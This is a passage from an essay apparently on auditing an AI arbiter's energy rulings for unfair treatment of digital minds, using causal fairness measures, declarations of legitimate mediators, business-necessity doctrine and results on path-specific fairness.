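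An auditor can make the same mistake. A digital mind may need little energy for an innocent reason, such as having an efficient chip. That could justify giving it less energy, but not disbelieving its testimony or refusing to refund money it was owed. Whoever declares a mediator legitimate should say which kinds of dispute the declaration covers, because the pathway includes the mediator's effect on the ruling as well as substrate's effect on the mediator.

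### How large a gap must be to matter

With the tolerance of 3 units from the earlier test plan, this arbiter fails under all eight declarations. With a tolerance of 10, it passes if all three mediators are declared acceptable. With a tolerance of 15, it also passes if only copyability and resource need are declared acceptable. Raising the tolerance can therefore make a failing arbiter pass, just as declaring another mediator acceptable can, and it attracts less attention.

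Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, notes that equality between groups may in practice allow a range of tolerable differences. Statistics can show whether a gap exceeds the range, but not how wide the range should be. The auditor could avoid setting a range by reporting only the size of each gap, but she would still have to decide how many stories to write. Detecting a gap of one unit as reliably as a gap of three takes about nine times as many stories, so her decision depends on which gaps she judges too small to look for.

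The auditor's choice of measure can also make a gap seem trivial or enormous. At the rates in the energy dispute, eight units of energy would keep a human alive for eight months or run a digital mind for eighty years. The digital mind's loss is vast when measured in years of running time, but it needs only a tenth of a unit to get through the shortage. The auditor should report the gap in energy, in running time, and in what each party could no longer do.

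### Power over the result

If the audit used only one declaration, whoever chose it could largely decide the result. A company that runs the arbiter would presumably declare all three mediators legitimate and report a shortfall of eight units. An advocate for digital minds might declare none legitimate and report a shortfall of 40.

Hinsch describes a comparable problem as "fairness shopping". Developers can choose between two statistical measures of fairness that a system usually cannot satisfy together, and he expects companies to choose in their own economic interest. To prevent this, he argues that only one of the measures, whether predictions are equally reliable for every group, is a valid test of procedural fairness. His solution would not help here, because checking reliability requires comparing predictions with outcomes. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid the loan,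 but no later event shows how much energy a claimant should have received.

Publishing the full table makes it harder to cherry-pick a figure, since anyone can compare it with the other seven. Fixing the declaration before the first award stops anyone from picking the most convenient row afterwards. But neither stops an influential company from getting a favourable declaration adopted in advance.

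The full table also has a drawback. Because its eight rows are the same size, readers may think the eight views are equally reasonable, although few people would defend a view that copyability may legitimately affect a ruling but resource need may not. If the auditor marks the rows she considers serious, she is no longer neutral between them.

The auditor can be neutral between declarations of which pathways are legitimate, but only after making non-neutral choices about the variables, the default and the scale. This limited neutrality is still useful, because a critic can point to a particular choice and ask her to repeat the audit without it. But her findings are conditional on the declarations, so someone has to choose one before an arbiter can pass or fail.

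### Who should choose the declaration

A legislature has the strongest claim to settle a moral question for a whole society because it can debate the question in public, bind every arbiter in advance, and revise its decision later. But digital minds may have no vote, in which case legislators answer only to humans. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies could write the declaration. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, which is a good reason to give any such law an expiry date.

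The parties could instead agree on a declaration themselves. This would be difficult once a dispute had begun, because the digital mind would want a short declaration and the human a long one. Agreement would be easier when they first joined the settlement, before either had seen how the arbiter rules. Even then, the human would know that nobody can copy her, and this could affect which declaration she preferred.

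Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. They suggest, among other things, that the less sophisticated party design the system and the more sophisticated one inspect it, which makes it harder to hide a trick. The plan fails if the less sophisticated party cannot design a good enough system. A declaration may be only a page long, so a human could draft it and let the digital mind check it. Consent is a harder problem, because a company could have built the digital mind to agree to almost anything, and two parties cannot consent on behalf of copies that do not exist yet.

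A panel of humans and digital minds would give both sides a voice, if they could agree on how many seats a thousand copies should have. The panel would also need to be careful about how it votes. Suppose it has three members:

| Member | Mediators the member accepts | Unresolved effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Copyability, pausability | −20 |
| Ben | Copyability, resource need | −13 |
| Cleo | Pausability, resource need | −23 |
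| Panel, voting on each mediator | All three | −8 |

The panel accepts each of the three mediators by two votes to one, so it reports a smaller shortfall than any of its members would. The panel can avoid this by voting on whole declarations. If no declaration wins, it can report the range from −23 to −13.

Letting the arbiter choose which pathways are legitimate would be the worst option, because it would set the standard by which it is judged. Its answer could still be informative. If it declares only resource need before the audit, and the auditor then finds that copyability changes its awards, either it has misreported its reasons or it does not know them. But this would only test consistency, so an arbiter with terrible principles could pass. Bostrom and Shulman think trustworthy AI could help settle factual disagreements, but they call questions of ethics, religion and politics particularly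 fraught. An AI system might reasonably determine how quickly engineers can copy a claimant, while leaving others to decide whether that should matter.

As long as digital minds have no vote, the best arrangement is probably for a mixed panel to propose complete declarations of which pathways are legitimate, and for a legislature to adopt one for a fixed term. The legislature would give the declaration authority, and the panel would at least ensure that digital minds were consulted.

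### Business necessity

Courts already make decisions of this kind. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group. An exception for *business necessity* lets an employer use a criterion correlated with a protected attribute if it is relevant to the job. Plečko and Bareinboim express this in causal terms by measuring how much of a disparity comes from mechanisms that business necessity does not cover. That quantity closely resembles the unresolved effect, with the court's list of necessary criteria as the declaration.

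The precedent suggests that some choices that look technical are choices about what to permit. *Statistical parity* requires favourable decisions to be equally common in each group, while *predictive parity* requires predictions to be equally reliable. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that these measures, which researchers often treat as rival definitions of fairness, belong to one spectrum connected by the idea of business necessity. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly observe that their criterion becomes a causal version of statistical parity if the analyst accepts no resolving variables. An auditor who claims to have avoided the moral question by adopting a standard measure may therefore have decided, without noticing, which pathways are legitimate.

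European law limits which reasons a court can accept. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that a decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination if it is proportionate, but can almost never justify direct discrimination. Using a criterion counts as direct discrimination if the criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, the European Court of Justice held that pregnancy is linked to sex in this way.

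If a similar law protected substrate, a digital mind could argue that copyability resembles pregnancy. Not all women are pregnant, but a decision-maker who penalises pregnancy burdens only women. Likewise, not all digital minds are copyable, but one who penalises copyability burdens only digital minds. The same argument would apply to pausability but not to resource need, which can be high or low for both humans and digital minds. On this reading, only two rows of the table would remain available, with shortfalls of 40 and 28 units. A court might disagree, since Weerts and colleagues describe the case law as intuitive and sometimes inconsistent.

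### A permitted reason can still weigh too much

Permission to use a reason does not limit how much weight the arbiter gives it. Consider an arbiter with no direct preference for humans but a much larger deduction for copyability:

```
award = 60 − 50C − 5P + 2R
```

This arbiter gives the digital mind nine units. A copyable, pausable human with the same need would also get nine, so the unresolved effect is zero and the arbiter passes if all three mediators are acceptable. The original arbiter fails the same test, although it gives the digital mind four times as much.

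Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) show in *Mind the Gap* how a permitted difference can grow. Suppose a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. It then adopts a system that uses only gender and past hiring data to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, and accepts everyone whose chance is at least 50%. The system accepts every man and no women. The gap grows from two percentage points to 100 solely because the system turns a score into a yes or a no.

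They therefore propose two strengths of business necessity. Under the weak version, a permitted pathway may carry whatever difference already exists in the real outcome, but the step from score to decision must not increase or reduce it. The strong version leaves that step unrestricted. Before their audit procedure can be used, someone must specify both the permitted pathways and the strength.

They illustrate this with data on a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, use to predict reoffending. In their scenario, a court has permitted every influence of race except the direct one. The auditors find a direct effect of race on the tool's predictions but no significant direct effect on actual reoffending, so the tool fails. They also find that turning scores into decisions widens differences along the permitted pathways. The court has not ruled on that, so the auditors prepare an argument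 for the next hearing. An auditor of the energy dispute who receives an incomplete declaration should likewise send it back rather than complete it herself.

Weak business necessity works when the auditor can compare the prediction with an outcome, such as reoffending. An award of energy has no such outcome, but the auditor can compare the deduction with other things. Suppose the arbiter says it deducts energy because copies will need some later. Suppose also that a copyable claimant produces two copies on average before the power returns, and that each copy uses two units.

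| Check | Result for the 50-unit deduction | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the cost it should cover | The copies use four units, so the deduction is 12.5 times too large | Whether a claimant should pay for copies that do not exist yet |
| Compare it with a deduction for a similar human | A human whose relatives will soon arrive and use four units loses only four | Whether relatives and copies are alike |
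| Look for a milder rule | An order that copies share the award protects the reserve with no deduction | How much risk to the reserve is acceptable |
| Look at what the claimant has left | Nine units | The least that any claimant should have |

Comparing the deduction with the energy the copies will use requires the least moral input, because engineers can estimate that energy. The comparison would also flag the original arbiter's deduction of 15 units, which is nearly four times that amount. The search for a milder rule has a precedent in German anti-discrimination law. As Hinsch explains, that law requires a criterion to serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

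The last check matters because the same deduction can harm some claimants far more than others. Hinsch gives the example of a low credit rating caused by moving house often, which may do much more damage to someone with little income and education than to a well-paid professional. He concludes that checking the average burden is not enough, and that the burden on the most disadvantaged people must also be reasonable. He thinks philosophy cannot determine exactly how large that burden may be, so informed common sense and ultimately a fair political process must decide. The auditor can tell the people deciding how many claimants would fall below any minimum they are considering.

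### When the measurement becomes a rule

Requiring arbiters to pass the audit could make their rulings worse. To study the effects of requiring decisions to satisfy causal definitions of fairness, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college with 100,000 applicants, in which one racial group had fewer educational opportunities and so had lower test scores on average. They judged each admissions policy by how many graduates it produced and how many students it admitted from the disadvantaged group. For every causal definition they plotted, some other available policy did better on both measures than the best policy that satisfied the definition.

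When Nilforoshan and colleagues applied path-specific fairness to forbid the influence of race through unequal access to test preparation, the college had to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. For example, suppose the college admits 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, and one high scorer would have been equally likely to score high or low if race had affected her preparation differently. Her chance of admission would then have been 50% instead of 80%, so the policy is unfair to her by this definition. If every applicant could have had any score, any preference for high scores creates the same problem, and only a lottery removes it.

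Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the loss extends beyond their simulation. For almost every possible population, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost every", all the stakeholders they consider would prefer a different policy to one that satisfies path-specific fairness. Those stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within a racial group and differ only in how much they value diversity. The proof does not cover someone who values causal fairness for its own sake and could accept fewer graduates to achieve it.

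The lottery result has exceptions too. If race lowered every affected applicant's score by exactly ten points, the college could satisfy the definition by setting that group's cutoff ten points lower. If the college also recorded age, and race did not influence age, it could select by age, though that does not seem like an improvement. The result also does not cover versions of path-specific fairness that compare averages across broader groups of applicants, though the more general loss usually remains.

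These theorems are not an objection to an audit that only measures, because an auditor who reports a shortfall of 28 units has changed no rulings and made nobody worse off. The theorems also concern a college with a limited number of places, so they do not automatically apply to an arbiter that divides energy. But if a legislature bans arbiters that fail the audit, developers will build arbiters to pass it, and a similar loss can occur.

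Take the earlier case in which a human and a digital mind each use one unit a month, and pausing the digital mind lets both survive the year on twelve units. A sensible arbiter guarantees the restart and gives the human the whole reserve. Now suppose that an unplanned loss of power would destroy the digital mind, and that the legislature has not declared pausability. The digital mind's biological partner cannot be paused, so the arbiter would give that partner six units. The digital mind received none, so the unresolved effect is −6 and the arbiter fails. To pass, it would have to split the reserve equally, and both parties would die after six months.

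The auditor can help prevent this by reporting what would happen to each party if the arbiter closed the gap. Nilforoshan and colleagues would go further and choose policies directly by their expected consequences, with any preference for diversity stated openly in the goal. They acknowledge that those consequences are hard to estimate, and that it is hard to find out what people want. A legislature would face both problems in the energy dispute, but it could at least see that enforcing this declaration would kill the claimant it was meant to protect.
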